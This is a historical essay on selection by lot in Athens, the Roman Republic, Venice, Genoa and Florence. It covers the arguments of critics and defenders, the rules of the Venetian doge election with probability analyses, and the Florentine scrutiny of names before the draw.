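The secretaries make a better test than the generals and treasurers, who had different jobs, because the Athenians switched this one office from vote to lot in the 360s. The share of secretaries from demes near the city fell from 38 to 16 percent. But at the same time the Athenians lengthened the term from a tenth of a year to a full year and opened the office, previously limited to councillors, to any citizen. The later figure is also based on only 32 names. And because men inherited their deme, the figures show where a man's family was registered rather than where he lived.

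Taylor found little sign that candidates bought votes. She suggests that rich men from the city were better known and more eager to compete, and that more people who lived nearby turned out to vote for them. The turnout explanation does not fit well with her finding that the citizens who proposed decrees in the Assembly came from all over the territory. The city's advantage may also have faded. Hansen (1983), in *Political Activity and the Organization of Attica in the Fourth Century B.C.*, places only 23 percent of 53 fourth-century generals in the city region, though he may have drawn its boundary differently.

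### The critics

Xenophon's Socrates says that the true rulers are the people who know how to rule. He excludes men chosen by lot, men "elected by just anyone", and men who seize power by force or fraud. His objection to the lot therefore applies to most elections too, and he offers no practical way of finding people who know how to rule.

Defenders of Athens can reply that the lot filled jobs an ordinary man could learn, on boards where he had help, while the Assembly elected its generals. Plato had compared the state to a ship that needs a skilled captain, and Hansen answers that the Athenians drew lots to make sure it had no captain. The people made the decisions, and officials carried them out. Athenians made some of their worst decisions by vote, such as condemning the generals who had just won the sea battle of Arginusae. Malkin and Blok defend the system by pointing out that Athens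 won wars and managed its economy under it. This shows that the lot was compatible with competent government, but elected generals led the wars, so it doesn't show how much credit the lot deserves.

In the *Areopagiticus*, a speech from the 350s BC, the orator Isocrates claimed that earlier Athenians had chosen the best men for each task. He thought this more democratic than drawing lots, because voters could choose supporters of democracy, while a lot could give office to someone who wanted to overthrow it. The lot could indeed select an oligarch, but he would be one of ten officials and serve for one year, and his enemies could accuse him at the examination. Elections could also go wrong. Isocrates himself complained elsewhere that Athens punished bribery with death and then elected the most blatant bribers as generals. According to Aristotle, the city of Heraia switched to the lot because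 of intrigue at elections.

Plato objected that a lot treats unequal people as equals. In the *Laws* he contrasts arithmetical equality, which gives everyone the same, with a better kind that gives more honour to those who deserve more. Broome's proportional claims are a related idea. Yet Plato keeps some use of the lot in his ideal city to avoid angering the many. To fill three posts of city commissioner, voters pick six men from the richest class, and three of the six are then chosen by lot.

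### Whether the gods chose

The nineteenth-century historian Fustel de Coulanges believed that Athenians drew their magistrates by lot to learn the will of the gods. Hansen replied that no reliable source proves a religious origin for the practice. Demont thinks Hansen's reply goes too far. The draws for office took place in the sanctuary of Theseus. Plato also lists the lot last among the accepted titles to rule and calls it dear to the gods, which suggests that his readers were familiar with the idea.

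Demont also cites a case from 352 BC, when the Athenians could not decide whether to leave some sacred land uncultivated. They wrote the two options on identical strips of tin, shuffled them, put one in a gold vase and one in a silver vase, and asked the oracle at Delphi which vase to follow. Malkin and Blok would call this a separate kind of lottery. They say that Greeks did consult the gods by lot, but that most draws had nothing to do with divination, and they know of no oracle that ordered a draw. In their view, the Athenians themselves, rather than the gods, selected the magistrates.

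Many Athenians probably felt that the gods approved of the lot without believing that the gods chose the winners. If they had thought that a god picked their officials, it would have been strange to question each man selected about his taxes and let a jury reject him. This examination is better evidence of their beliefs than the temple ceremony, which is well attested but could have been held whether or not people thought a god decided the result. Precautions against cheating don't settle the question either, since Novgorod took them while believing that God chose its bishops.

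### Smaller pools

Athens lost its democracy twice near the end of a long war with Sparta. In 411 BC, after a disastrous expedition to Sicily, the Assembly voted to hand the city to a narrower government, mainly in the hope of an alliance with Persia. The new rulers, called the Four Hundred, dissolved the council, whose members had been chosen by lot, a month before its term ended and took its place. They also abolished pay for most offices. Their draft constitution still used lots to fill minor posts and to decide the order in which four councils would govern, but only about 5,000 men, those best able to serve with their money or in person, would have had full political rights. The regime lasted four months, and the full democracy soon returned.

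Sparta won the war in 404 BC and backed a group of thirty men, who appointed a council and magistrates from a thousand candidates they had chosen themselves. Aristotle says the thirty put at least 1,500 people to death. The democrats recovered the city in 403 BC and restored the draws. Aristotle's detailed account describes the system that followed.

The kingdom of Macedon defeated Athens in 338 BC but left its democracy in place. After a failed revolt in 322 BC, the Macedonians stationed a garrison there and restricted political rights to men with property worth at least 2,000 drachmas. Democracy and wealth restrictions each returned more than once over the following centuries. Athenians were still drawing lots in the second century BC, sometimes under governments that reserved office for wealthier men. The surviving stone machines used for drawing lots date from that century.

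## Rome: lots drawn between elected magistrates

In the Roman Republic, which lasted from about 509 to 27 BC, voters elected the magistrates, and a lot usually decided which of them got which task. Each year the voters elected two consuls, who had equal power and led the main armies, and a number of praetors, who judged lawsuits, governed overseas territories or commanded smaller forces. A draw could send the wrong man to a war, but only one the voters had already elected to office.

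The Romans drew lots for many other things. *Sortitio in Ancient Rome* (Rafferty, 2024), a review of Julie Bothorel's *Gouverner par le hasard* (2023), mentions plots of land, jurors and guard duty in camp. But the men who drew for commands came from a small ruling class. *La place de Rome dans l'histoire du tirage au sort* (2025) calls this a "distributive aristocracy" because a draw makes the members of its pool equal but, if the pool is small, shares out power among only a few.

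### Agree or draw

The senate, a council made up mostly of former magistrates, first named the year's commands, which might be a territory, a fleet or a war against a particular enemy. The magistrates then drew lots for them. In 169 BC the senate also fixed the number of troops for Macedonia and for Italy before the two consuls drew for those commands, so that neither could use his influence to get a larger army.

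The senate regularly told the consuls to agree between themselves or else cast lots. Most of the evidence comes from *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), the history of Rome that Livy wrote in the time of Augustus. The senate used the same formula for minor jobs. Livy reports that in 214 BC the consuls had to agree or draw lots to decide which of them would hold the election of censors.

Under this rule the consuls drew lots only if they could not agree, so neither had to accept less than an even chance of the better command. If one preferred Macedonia and the other Italy, they could agree at once, whereas a draw would have disappointed both half the time. If both wanted Macedonia, one had to persuade the other to give up his chance, and he usually had little to offer in return.

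In 190 BC both consuls, Lucius Scipio and Gaius Laelius, wanted Greece, because whoever got it would lead the war against King Antiochus. Laelius had a strong following in the senate. He suggested letting the senators choose instead of drawing lots, probably because he thought this would give him a better than even chance. Lucius consulted his brother Scipio Africanus, the general who had beaten Hannibal, and accepted. Africanus then told the senate that he would serve as his brother's deputy if Lucius got Greece. According to Livy, almost every senator voted for Lucius.

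The consuls of 171 BC also both wanted Macedonia. Gaius Cassius argued that he should have it without a draw, because his colleague Publius Licinius, when praetor, had sworn that religious duties kept him from leaving for a province. According to Livy, the senators thought it arrogant to deny a province to a man the people had elected consul. They ordered a draw, and Licinius won Macedonia.

The result of a draw was not always final. In 210 BC the consul Marcellus drew Sicily, where he had recently captured and plundered Syracuse. Sicilians who had come to Rome to complain about him were watching the draw. They wailed, put on mourning clothes and went from one senator's house to the next, saying that everyone would abandon the island if he returned. Marcellus offered to swap with his colleague Laevinus, who had drawn the war against Hannibal, but asked the senate not to order the swap because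 a formal transfer would humiliate him. Livy says the senators let him know what they wanted without passing a decree, and the consuls made the exchange themselves. The draw had been fair to both consuls, but it gave no part to the Sicilians, who had much more to lose from the result.

The earliest of these quarrels came in 295 BC, when the consul Fabius wanted the war in Etruria, north of Rome, where he had already fought. Most of the senate wanted to give it to him, but his colleague Decius insisted on drawing lots. Decius said he would gladly let Fabius have an honour, but giving one consul a dangerous war without a draw amounted to calling the other useless. He added that Rome ought to have two consuls who could both be trusted with such a war. The people voted to give Fabius the command. Livy wrote his account nearly three centuries later and probably composed the speeches himself, so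 they are better evidence of what Romans of his own day thought a draw was for than of what the consuls said.

Decius's complaint is close to Bothorel's explanation of why Romans used the lot. As Rafferty summarises it, a draw gave a quick and legitimate result without judging anyone's worth, so it avoided ill will and left no grounds for complaint. A consul who lost a vote, unlike one who lost a draw, knew that the senate or the people had preferred his colleague. This also explains why Marcellus was willing to give up Sicily himself but not to have it taken from him.

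### The century that voted first

The Romans used another lot in the election itself. The assembly that elected consuls and praetors consisted of 193 centuries, groups of citizens sorted by wealth and age, and each century had one vote. The richest voted first, and voting stopped as soon as there was a majority, so the poorest seldom got a turn. The cavalry and the first of five property classes together originally had 98 centuries, enough to decide an election. After a reform that historians usually date to the third century BC, they probably had 88, so the second class often had to vote too.

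From about the time of that reform, officials drew one century by lot to vote before all the others. Hollard, in *Centurie prérogative et confusio suffragiorum*, says that they probably drew from the first-class centuries of younger men, of which each of Rome's 35 tribes had one, but left out the two tribes with the worst reputation. Some historians think that older men or the cavalry could also be drawn, but in every version the centuries in the draw were made up of rich men.

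The century, or voting group, that voted first cast only one of 193 votes, but Cicero, the orator and politician, called its vote an omen. At the election of consuls for 214 BC, the younger men of the Anio tribe were drawn by lot to vote first, and they began voting for Otacilius and Regillus. Fabius Maximus, the consul in charge, stopped them. He said that the next consuls would have to face Hannibal, explained why neither man was fit to do so, and sent the century back to vote again. This time it chose Marcellus and Fabius himself. Otacilius shouted that Fabius only wanted to stay in office, and Fabius warned him that his attendants were carrying axes. According to Livy, every other century then voted the same way.

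In the election for 210 BC, the younger men of the Veturian tribe voted for Manlius Torquatus and, again, Otacilius. Torquatus refused because his eyesight was bad, and told them to vote again with Hannibal in mind. They asked to consult the older men of their tribe, then chose Marcellus and Laevinus. Livy says all the other centuries voted the same way.

Both elections are imperfect evidence that the first vote swayed the rest, though historians cite them for this. Everyone present had also heard a respected man explain what was at stake, and the later centuries may have been following him. Romans can hardly have regarded the first vote as a binding message from the gods, since each time the century went back and voted differently. There was also a practical reason to follow an early result. Rich voters who wanted to back a winner, or to avoid a split in wartime, needed a common signal,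 and the vote of a century picked by lot was one that no candidate had arranged.

Candidates clearly valued the first vote. Hollard reports that in 54 BC two of them offered ten million sesterces for the support of the century that would vote first. They could not have known which century that would be, so presumably they promised the money to whichever one was drawn.

Gaius Gracchus, a reforming tribune (an official elected to protect ordinary citizens), proposed a much larger use of the lot. He wanted to mix the five property classes together and call their centuries in random order, so that poorer men would sometimes vote early and set the example. The only direct mention of his plan is in a letter to Caesar attributed to the historian Sallust, which may not be genuine, and Hollard thinks the plan very probably never took effect. It would have changed only the order of voting, and the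 rich would still have had far more centuries than their numbers justified.

### Whether Jupiter had a say

Magistrates drew lots for their commands in front of the temple of Jupiter on the Capitoline hill. In *Public Office in Early Rome* (1998), Roberta Stewart argues that the draw was a religious act by which Jupiter permitted a magistrate to take up his command. Nathan Rosenstein had written in 1995 that he saw no sign of religious feeling in Rome's public lots. According to a 1999 review of Stewart's book, also titled *Public Office in Early Rome*, she demolished his argument.

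Agreements between consuls are the main difficulty for Stewart, because Marcellus should not have been able to trade Sicily away if Jupiter had approved him for it. She answers that such agreements developed later, encouraged by military emergencies in the early third century BC and by voters who kept re-electing pairs of colleagues who worked well together. The reviewer adds that Jupiter had permitted Marcellus to go to Sicily but had not ordered him to. This accounts for the exchange of 210 BC, but it works less well for consuls who agreed beforehand and never drew, since they would have left for their wars without the permission that the draw was supposed to give.

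The most plausible view is somewhere in between. Loriol, in *Sortition and Divination in Ancient Rome*, finds that Romans thought of divine involvement as a matter of degree. Sometimes they assumed only that the gods were paying attention to a rite, and sometimes they told stories in which a striking omen accompanied a draw. Livy's Decius fits this description. He prays to Jupiter for an equal chance in the lot, which suggests he thinks the god might ensure that the draw is fair.

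*La place de Rome dans l'histoire du tirage au sort* agrees that Romans did not draw lots for office to ask what the gods wanted. But it warns against sorting Roman practice into lots for distributing things and lots for divination, a distinction inherited from medieval Christians such as Aquinas. Bothorel argues that the draw was under the gods' protection, and Rafferty complains that she never says clearly whether Romans believed a god decided the result. Romans may not have shared one belief about this. A senator could have thought it impious to cheat in front of Jupiter's temple and still have regarded the result as luck.

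### Cheating and exceptions

Some Romans cheated, or at least hinted that they had. Cicero, who was consul in 63 BC, wrote to Metellus Celer, a praetor of that year who had drawn a good province, that he would say nothing about the draw except that his fellow consul had done nothing in it without his knowledge. Bothorel looked for odd patterns in the careers of men who drew commands and, Rafferty reports, tentatively concluded that there was little rigging in the period Livy covers and not much more in Cicero's day. Such a search would miss occasional fraud, because a consul who cheated once to get the better of two commands would have the same record as one who won it on an even chance, and few men were consul often enough for a run of luck to look suspicious.

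More commonly, the Romans avoided the lot by keeping a command out of the draw. The senate often extended a general's term so that his post didn't enter the next year's draw, as it did for several commanders in 210 BC. In a Russian article on the quaestors, who were junior magistrates, Dementieva describes both a legal rule that they draw lots for their duties and a practice of the senate assigning those duties. The people could also vote to give someone a command directly, as they did for Fabius. Day (2017) argues in *The People's Rôle in Allocating Provincial Commands in the Middle Roman Republic* that such votes prevented or settled disputes within the elite and so helped keep Rome stable.

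### Commands too large to draw for

The senate had usually named the consuls' commands after the election, when it knew who would draw lots for them. It could therefore reserve a promising war for two friends or give two enemies dull commands, and the draw could not correct that. A law that Gaius Gracchus carried in about 123 BC required the senate to name the consuls' commands before the election and barred tribunes from vetoing its choice. The lot still decided which consul got which command. But political fights moved to other stages of the allocation, especially the vote on each governor's troops and money. Brice (2020), reviewing Rafferty's *Provincial Allocations in Rome 123–52 BCE*, describes a process that had become drawn out and messy.

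By then Romans were also losing faith in the men who drew lots. Rafferty argues that the lot worked only while the people thought the ruling class broadly competent, and that this confidence was gone by the time of the general Marius. In 107 BC, after years of embarrassing war in North Africa, the people voted to give Marius the command there, although the senate had left it with another general. Drawing lots between two consuls was harmless when either would do, but voters who believed that many nobles were incompetent or corrupt wanted to choose the general themselves.

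Doubts about competence cannot fully explain why the Romans sometimes overrode the lot. In 88 BC the consul Sulla drew the command against King Mithridates in the east. He was a proven general, and nobody could reasonably have thought him unfit for the war. But Marius, then nearly seventy, wanted the command for the glory and plunder, and a tribune had the people transfer it to him. Sulla's soldiers were willing to fight to keep it, so he marched them into Rome and took it back.

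Losing a draw had mattered less in earlier years. The consul who missed Macedonia in 171 BC still got Italy and two legions, and commands normally lasted a year, though the senate could extend them. Nothing comparable to the new commands would have been left for a loser. In 67 BC the people gave Pompey authority across the whole Mediterranean to fight pirates, and the next year they gave him the war against Mithridates. In 59 BC they voted Caesar a five-year command in northern Italy and the Balkans, to which the senate added Gaul beyond the Alps. A rival who lost a draw for a command like Caesar's would have faced a man with a loyal army for years, and winning the next year's draw could not have made up for that.

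Pompey tried to repair the system in 52 BC with a law that made magistrates wait five years after leaving office before they governed a province. Governing became a separate job, and a candidate could no longer count on a province straight away to pay his election debts. Rafferty calls it one of the most farsighted laws of the late Republic, though Brice thinks this judgment needs more evidence. There was little time to see whether the law worked before civil war broke out in 49 BC. Caesar, who started the war, complained that his enemies had shared out provinces among themselves that January and had left the lots of two eligible former consuls out of the draw.

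Augustus, who ended the civil wars and became the first emperor, kept the draw but removed the danger of assigning large armies by lot. From 27 BC he held the provinces where most of the army was stationed and governed them through deputies he chose. Former consuls and praetors still drew lots for the other provinces, which were mostly peaceful.

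## Venice: alternating lots and votes to elect the doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles of Venice chose their head of state, the doge, in ten rounds of drawing lots and voting. They used lots only to pick electors, and the last group of electors chose the doge by vote. The Romans, by contrast, elected their magistrates first and then drew lots to share out the commands.

A doge served for life. The early doges had real power, and MUVE's *Il Doge* (2025), a guide from the city's museums, describes hereditary successions, conflicts and violent deaths. By the eleventh century the Venetians had given the doge councillors and made him swear an oath that limited his powers. Raines (2023), in *Il patriziato veneziano tra eredità repubblicana e modelli monarchici*, describes how the nobles later came to see him as only the first among equals. In 1400 they forbade anyone to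 address him as "my lord". Yet he presided over every council and, as History Walks Venice's *Doge* explains, could propose any law in any of them without consulting anyone first. A family that kept the office for several generations might have turned it back into a monarchy.

The voters came from the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen that had 480 members in 1172 and eventually more than 2,000. From 1297 a man who wanted to join generally had to show that his father had been a member, and membership became hereditary. Only members aged thirty or over took part in the draw for electors.

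### From eleven electors to ten rounds

The Venetians reached the rules of 1268 after almost a century of trial and error. Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, begins the story in 1172, when an assassin killed Doge Vitale II Michiel. Until then a popular assembly had elected the doge, but now the Great Council appointed eleven electors instead. From 1178 the council named four men, who chose forty others, each with the approval of at least three of the four. The forty then elected the doge by simple majority. In 1229 their vote was tied, so the Venetians settled that election by lot and afterwards added a forty-first elector to prevent another tie.

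A faction that won over three of the four men could fill all forty places. The rules of 1268 made this much harder by adding lotteries between the votes. Molinari thinks the aim was to stop any family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control of the republic.

| Round | Method | Chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 men from the Great Council | none |
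| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | none |
| 3 | Vote | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | none |
| 5 | Vote | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | none |
| 7 | Vote | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | none |
| 9 | Vote | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Florence and Aragon vetted names first and then drew officeholders from bags, but in Venice a vote always came last. Every vote required more than a bare majority, and the four votes for electors required three-quarters, rounded up. The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) point out in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that this prevented two or three small factions from combining to outvote the largest one. No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote.

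Fordham University's *The Chronicles of Venice* reprints an account of the 1268 election that made Lorenzo Tiepolo doge. Each member of the council took a ball of wax, and thirty of them contained a piece of parchment marked "Lector". The councillors broke the balls open in front of everyone. From the fourth round on, an eleven-year-old boy drew a ball from a hat for each man. The chronicler says eight of the twelve electors had to agree in the fifth round, but modern historians say nine.

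During an election the electors lived in a wing of the palace with boarded windows, beds and a kitchen, and could not communicate with anyone outside. Molinari reports that the first nine rounds took three days on average, and that whole elections averaged about four days in the fourteenth century and twelve in the early seventeenth. In 1618 the electors took 30 days to choose Nicolò Donà, who died 35 days later.

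### Nine men and seven votes

In the third round, nine men whom chance had brought together had to find seven votes for each of forty names. Suppose that 60 percent of the council supports one candidate and 40 percent supports his rival. If the nine draws are independent, each man drawn has a 60 percent chance of belonging to the larger faction. The chance that exactly k of the nine belong to it is

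C(9,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k),

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k men out of nine. This comes to 16.1 percent for seven men, 6.0 percent for eight and 1.0 percent for all nine, so the larger faction has the seven votes it needs about 23 percent of the time. Swapping 0.6 and 0.4 gives the smaller faction's chance of having seven votes, which is about 2.5 percent. In the remaining 74 percent of cases, or about three draws in four, neither faction can name anybody without help from the other, so they have to bargain.

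The draws were not quite independent, because each man drawn left one fewer member of his faction in the pool. With 480 members the effect is small, and Mowbray and Gollmann's exact formula gives 75 percent. They also find that a minority of 138 men, about 29 percent of the council, would force a negotiation more often than not. In such a negotiation, either side could have stalled the election indefinitely, though no election of a doge ever stalled.

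A faction that got seven of the nine had usually won the whole election, provided it had at least 43 members from different families. It could fill all forty places in the third round with its own men, so the next draw could pick only them, and so on up to the seventh round, where it would fill at least 43 of the 45 places. The draw of eleven could then include at most two outsiders, which left the faction with the nine votes it needed to name all forty-one final electors.

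When neither faction has seven votes, Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the two split the next committee's seats in proportion to their numbers. Their figures imply that a candidate with 40 percent support becomes doge about one time in three, while he would have no chance in an ordinary majority vote of the council. If the nine men elected the doge by majority, he would win about 27 percent of the time, so the later rounds improve his chances a little.

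The calculation assumes that voters never change sides, although days in a locked palace gave real electors plenty of opportunity to do so. It also ignores the rule against relatives on the same committee, which must have hurt factions built around a few large families. It shows how often the factions had to bargain, but not whether the minority got a compromise candidate, a few good posts or nothing. Assuming two factions is a reasonable simplification, since the old and new houses of the nobility often fought over the dogeship.

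Mowbray and Gollmann also simulated an election without fixed factions. They gave each noble a random list of ten favourites and ran the same election 10,000 times, so that only the draws varied. In each of three experiments, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times, although nobody had started with much of a lead. The rounds may therefore have helped nobles to settle on a compromise, though real nobles did not choose their favourites at random.

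### Small draws and large majorities

Molinari separates the effect of the lot from that of the supermajority. Suppose that all 100 members of an assembly vote and a candidate needs 80 votes. A minority can block the majority's candidate only if it has at least 21 members. Molinari assumes that when the assembly deadlocks, each faction's chance of electing its candidate is proportional to its size. Growing from 19 members to 21 therefore raises a minority's chance of winning from zero to 21 percent, which makes those two votes well worth buying. If the assembly draws ten electors by lot instead, the minority's chance rises smoothly with its size, so two members switching sides matters much less.

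In Molinari's model, a draw never gives a minority a better chance than its share of the assembly, and a higher threshold brings its chance closer to that share. Smaller committees help small minorities, but their effect on larger ones depends on the threshold. Some of these results follow directly from Molinari's assumption about deadlocks. Under a unanimity rule, every disagreement is a deadlock, so the minority gets exactly its share by assumption. It might do better than that if it were stubborn, or worse if it were frightened.

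Mowbray and Gollmann ask how many voters a briber would have to buy. In a simple majority vote, buying just over half the council guarantees a win. Under the Venetian rules, half the council gives him only an even chance, and by their formula a 90 percent chance would require about 77 percent of the council. But a briber with less money does better under the Venetian rules. If everyone else opposes him, buying 30 percent of the council gives him about a 19 percent chance, compared with none in a majority vote.

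These figures assume that he pays before the first draw. Waiting to pay only the final electors would cost less, but locking the palace and boarding its windows was supposed to prevent that. These measures could not stop him from promising money beforehand to any friend who was drawn, much as two Roman candidates did for the century that would vote first.

The rules may also have encouraged broad alliances. Mowbray and Gollmann imagine a doge who rewards his followers by dividing a fixed sum among them. Under the Venetian rules, each follower's expected reward before the election is highest in a faction of 357, about three-quarters of the council. Under simple majority voting, it is highest in a faction of just over half, whose members have a reason to keep others out.

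### Twenty-five votes out of forty-one

*64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) examines the final vote. Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. In 1988 the economists Caplin and Nalebuff proved that if voters' preferences are similar enough, a large enough supermajority requirement prevents such cycles, and about 64 percent is always sufficient. Coggins and Perali argue that Venice's requirement of 25 votes out of 41 is consistent with this result and contributed to the city's stability.

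Twenty-five out of 41 is only 61 percent, but the formula requires less than 64 percent when voters disagree about only a few things, so the Venetian rule could still satisfy it. The result also depends on a large electorate and a broad consensus, however, and 41 men from rival houses may have been too few and too divided. The number also has simpler possible explanations. Mowbray and Gollmann observe that 25 is three-fifths of 41, rounded up. It is also one more than the 24 families that Venetians traditionally regarded as the city's founders, so those families could not elect a doge without at least one other vote.

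Despite the lots, electors could still vote tactically in the last round. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an underdog, rose from 17 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly been voting for an unpopular candidate to frighten others into backing Foscari, and then all switched to Foscari at once. Foscari stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

### Why the rules were so complicated

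The rules had more steps than they needed. Mowbray and Gollmann's seven-round version, which they suggest for electing a leader in computer networks, gives a minority candidate almost exactly the same chance of winning as the Venetian rules did. At least one of the extra steps probably had a practical purpose. It is hard to mix 480 balls properly in an urn, so drawing thirty men and then nine of those thirty would have been fairer than drawing nine directly.

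They suspect that the complexity was mainly "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's phrase for public precautions that reassure people without making them safer. For several days the nobles watched one another follow the rules, which showed that they took the choice seriously and would obey whoever won, and reassured the city's customers and trading partners. There is no direct evidence that anybody planned this, but the Venetians did like to show off the procedure. A sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday parade gives the boy who drew the lots a prominent place and what looks like a special costume.

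The boy who drew the lots was the weakest point in the system. Mowbray and Gollmann say that a nobleman drew them until 1328, although the chronicle describes a child doing it in 1268. From 1328 an official prayed in St Mark's on election day and then picked the first boy he saw. A faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to wait outside. Nobody seems to have caught a boy cheating, but a well-trained one would have been hard to detect.

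### How much credit the rules deserve

Venice kept this procedure for more than five centuries, and Coggins and Perali are among those who link it to the republic's long life. But dynastic succession declined long before the lots were introduced in 1268. Seven of the 43 doges before that year came from the previous doge's family, six of them sons following their fathers. None did so between the middle of the eleventh century, when the Venetians stopped letting a doge appoint a co-ruler who was in effect his heir, and 1268. After 1268 it happened twice in 75 elections, both times with brothers.

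The office had also become less tempting. The doge had to pay state expenses himself, and strict laws kept him from profiting from the office. Voters preferred older men, and after 1268 doges served about seven years on average, compared with eleven before. A rival who lost to a man of seventy could expect another election fairly soon. The Venetians still elected at least one dangerous candidate under these rules, Marino Faliero, whom they executed for treason in 1355, seven months after his election. The republic survived him because the nobles could still remove a doge, a protection that no election procedure could have guaranteed.

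Some Venetian nobles broke the election rules. They had a word, *broglio*, for offences such as soliciting or exchanging votes. In The New York Review of Books in 1987, the historian Felix Gilbert discussed Donald Queller's research in the Venetian archives, which found nobles who sold their votes and others who slipped into a second queue to vote twice. Gilbert thought Queller had gone too far, because records of so many punishments also show how seriously the council took its rules. Both men could be right, since a council can punish fraud regularly without eliminating it.

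Much of this fraud concerned lesser offices. Venice had picked the electors for its magistrates by lot since 1273, so lots alone evidently didn't end vote-selling. Molinari reports that serious scandals were rare in elections of the doge and came mainly in the republic's declining years. In 1779 Paolo Renier won 40 of the 41 votes on the first ballot and, according to Italy On This Day, was rumoured to have bought the election.

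The system also kept power among very few people. Around 2,000 men monopolised politics in a Renaissance city of more than 100,000, and Mowbray and Gollmann count 70 of the 75 doges as coming from families that already sat in the council in 1297. This exclusivity may have made the results easier to accept, because a noble whose candidate lost kept his council seat and his chance in the next draw, and both he and the winner had an interest in keeping everybody else out. The procedure can explain some of the peace among the nobles, but it explains little about why the rest of the city put up with them.

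### Genoa's larger draw

Genoa was another Italian trading republic with a doge and two rival groups of nobles. In 1528, after a revolt led by Andrea Doria, reformers tried to abolish the factions by sorting all the noble families into 28 clans, called *alberghi*, many of which mixed old nobles with new. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the elections that followed. Each year the Genoese drew a Great Council of 400 by lot, with about the same number of men from every clan. Committees formed partly by lot and partly by vote narrowed the field to four candidates for doge, and the council elected one of them to a two-year term by simple majority.

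This system resembled Venice's mixture of lots and votes, but it gave the minority almost no say in choosing the doge. New nobles made up about 53 percent of the nobility in 1528. Molinari estimates that they had at least a 95 percent chance of a majority in the council, which would almost always let them choose the doge. The clans had only a small effect, which favoured the new nobles.

The main trouble for the old nobles was the size of the draw. If a city draws 400 men from a nobility of 1,500 or 2,000, each faction's share of the council will be close to its share of the nobility. With a draw of only nine, old nobles with 47 percent of the names would have held at least five places about 43 percent of the time. A higher voting threshold would also have helped them. Some of the council's other decisions required two-thirds of the votes, and the old nobles could nearly always block the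 ones they disliked.

Molinari assumes everyone voted with his faction, which was probably close to the truth in sixteenth-century Genoa. Later events fit the simulation well. Within a few years the Genoese had returned to an unwritten agreement to share power, with old and new nobles taking turns as doge, and the few breaches of it led to unrest. In 1547 they cut back the use of lots, which caused more trouble, and in 1576 they abolished the system of 28 clans. The voting rules they adopted that year lasted until 1797.

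A rule requiring seven votes from nine electors might not have brought peace to Genoa in 1528, because its clans were more rigid than any group in Venice, which made cooperation harder. Molinari warns in the article on Venice that forcing bitter enemies to bargain can lead to civil war.

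## Florence and Aragon: vetting followed by lot

Florentine elections ended with a drawing of lots, unlike Venetian elections, which ended with a vote. From 1328 the Florentines voted on which citizens were fit for the republic's highest offices, then put the approved names in bags and drew the officeholders from them. Towns under the kings of Aragon adopted a similar system in the fifteenth century. In both places, whoever chose the names in the bags could control the government without tampering with the draw.

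Florence had nearly 100,000 people before the plague of 1348 and perhaps half as many afterwards. Eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice, together called the Signoria, governed for two months at a time. They were advised by two colleges, one of twelve men who served for three months and one of sixteen who served for four. Filling these 37 posts required about 150 appointments a year.

Before 1328, the outgoing priors and the heads of the leading guilds had usually picked the next priors. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* describes a failure of this system in 1301, when the leader of one faction entered the city with French support and forced the election of a Signoria made up entirely of his own side. The poet Dante, a former prior from the losing faction, went into exile a few months later.

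By 1328, Italian cities had used lotteries for a century, but mostly to pick electors, as Venice did. Tanzini (2019), in *Langages et pratiques du tirage au sort dans la vie publique*, traces the change in Tuscany, where Florence and Siena began to approve a long list of future officeholders at once and then draw their names one by one over several years.

### From nomination to office

Neighbourhoods and guilds first submitted lists of names. Nominees had to belong to a guild, which excluded wage workers, and could not come from the old noble families that the city had barred from the top offices for their violence. According to *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022), the current holders of the top offices and 80 other prominent citizens then voted on each name, and those with a majority went into the bags. There were separate bags for each office,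 for each part of the city, and for the seven major guilds and the fourteen minor ones, so that a draw could not give every seat to the wool merchants of one district.

Most nominees failed. Klapisch-Zuber (2004), in *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)*, collects the figures that survive.

| Scrutiny | Nominated | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1343 | 3,446 | fewer than 345 | under 10% |
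| 1382 | about 5,000 | about 860 | 17% |
| 1391 | about 6,300 | 677 | 11% |
| 1411 | about 5,200 | 1,069 | 21% |
| 1433 | about 6,300 | 2,084 | 33% |

The pool grew while the population shrank, but the men approved in 1433 still made up only about 5 percent of the city's roughly 40,000 inhabitants.

According to the chronicler Stefani, whom Tanzini cites, six friars from outside Florence opened the ballot boxes after the scrutiny. The bags then went into a chest with three locks at the Franciscan church of Santa Croce. The head of the Franciscans there, the prior of a monastery outside the city, and a magistrate called the captain of the people each kept one key.

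Shortly before a term ended, officials carried the chest to the palace and a notary drew slips in front of the Signoria, starting with the oldest bags. A man whose name came out had been "seen" but not yet "seated". The notary set his slip aside if he had died, left the city or fallen behind on his taxes. Officeholders also had to be at least 30, or 40 for standard-bearer. After a term, a man could not return to the same office within a year or take another top office within four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. The notary kept drawing until he had filled every seat.

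Filling an office usually took several draws. Belloc and colleagues count 34,546 draws but only 10,375 terms of office between 1393 and 1479, so about seven slips in ten put no one in office. The true proportion was higher, because the clerks rarely recorded slips they set aside because of recent service.

One of the slips belonged to Zanobi Strozzi. Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues (2000), in *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532*, the database of these draws, show it unrolled beside the leather bags of 1431. Zanobi was 19 that year and could not have held any of the offices for another eleven years. This was not unusual, since fathers increasingly put forward sons who were under age, and in 1429 the city had begun to require proof of birth dates. Zanobi's name came up for the highest offices only once, in March 1472, when he would have been about 60. By then he was dead. (The notary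 probably drew a later slip, since the one from 1431 is still in the archive.)

### Waiting for a turn

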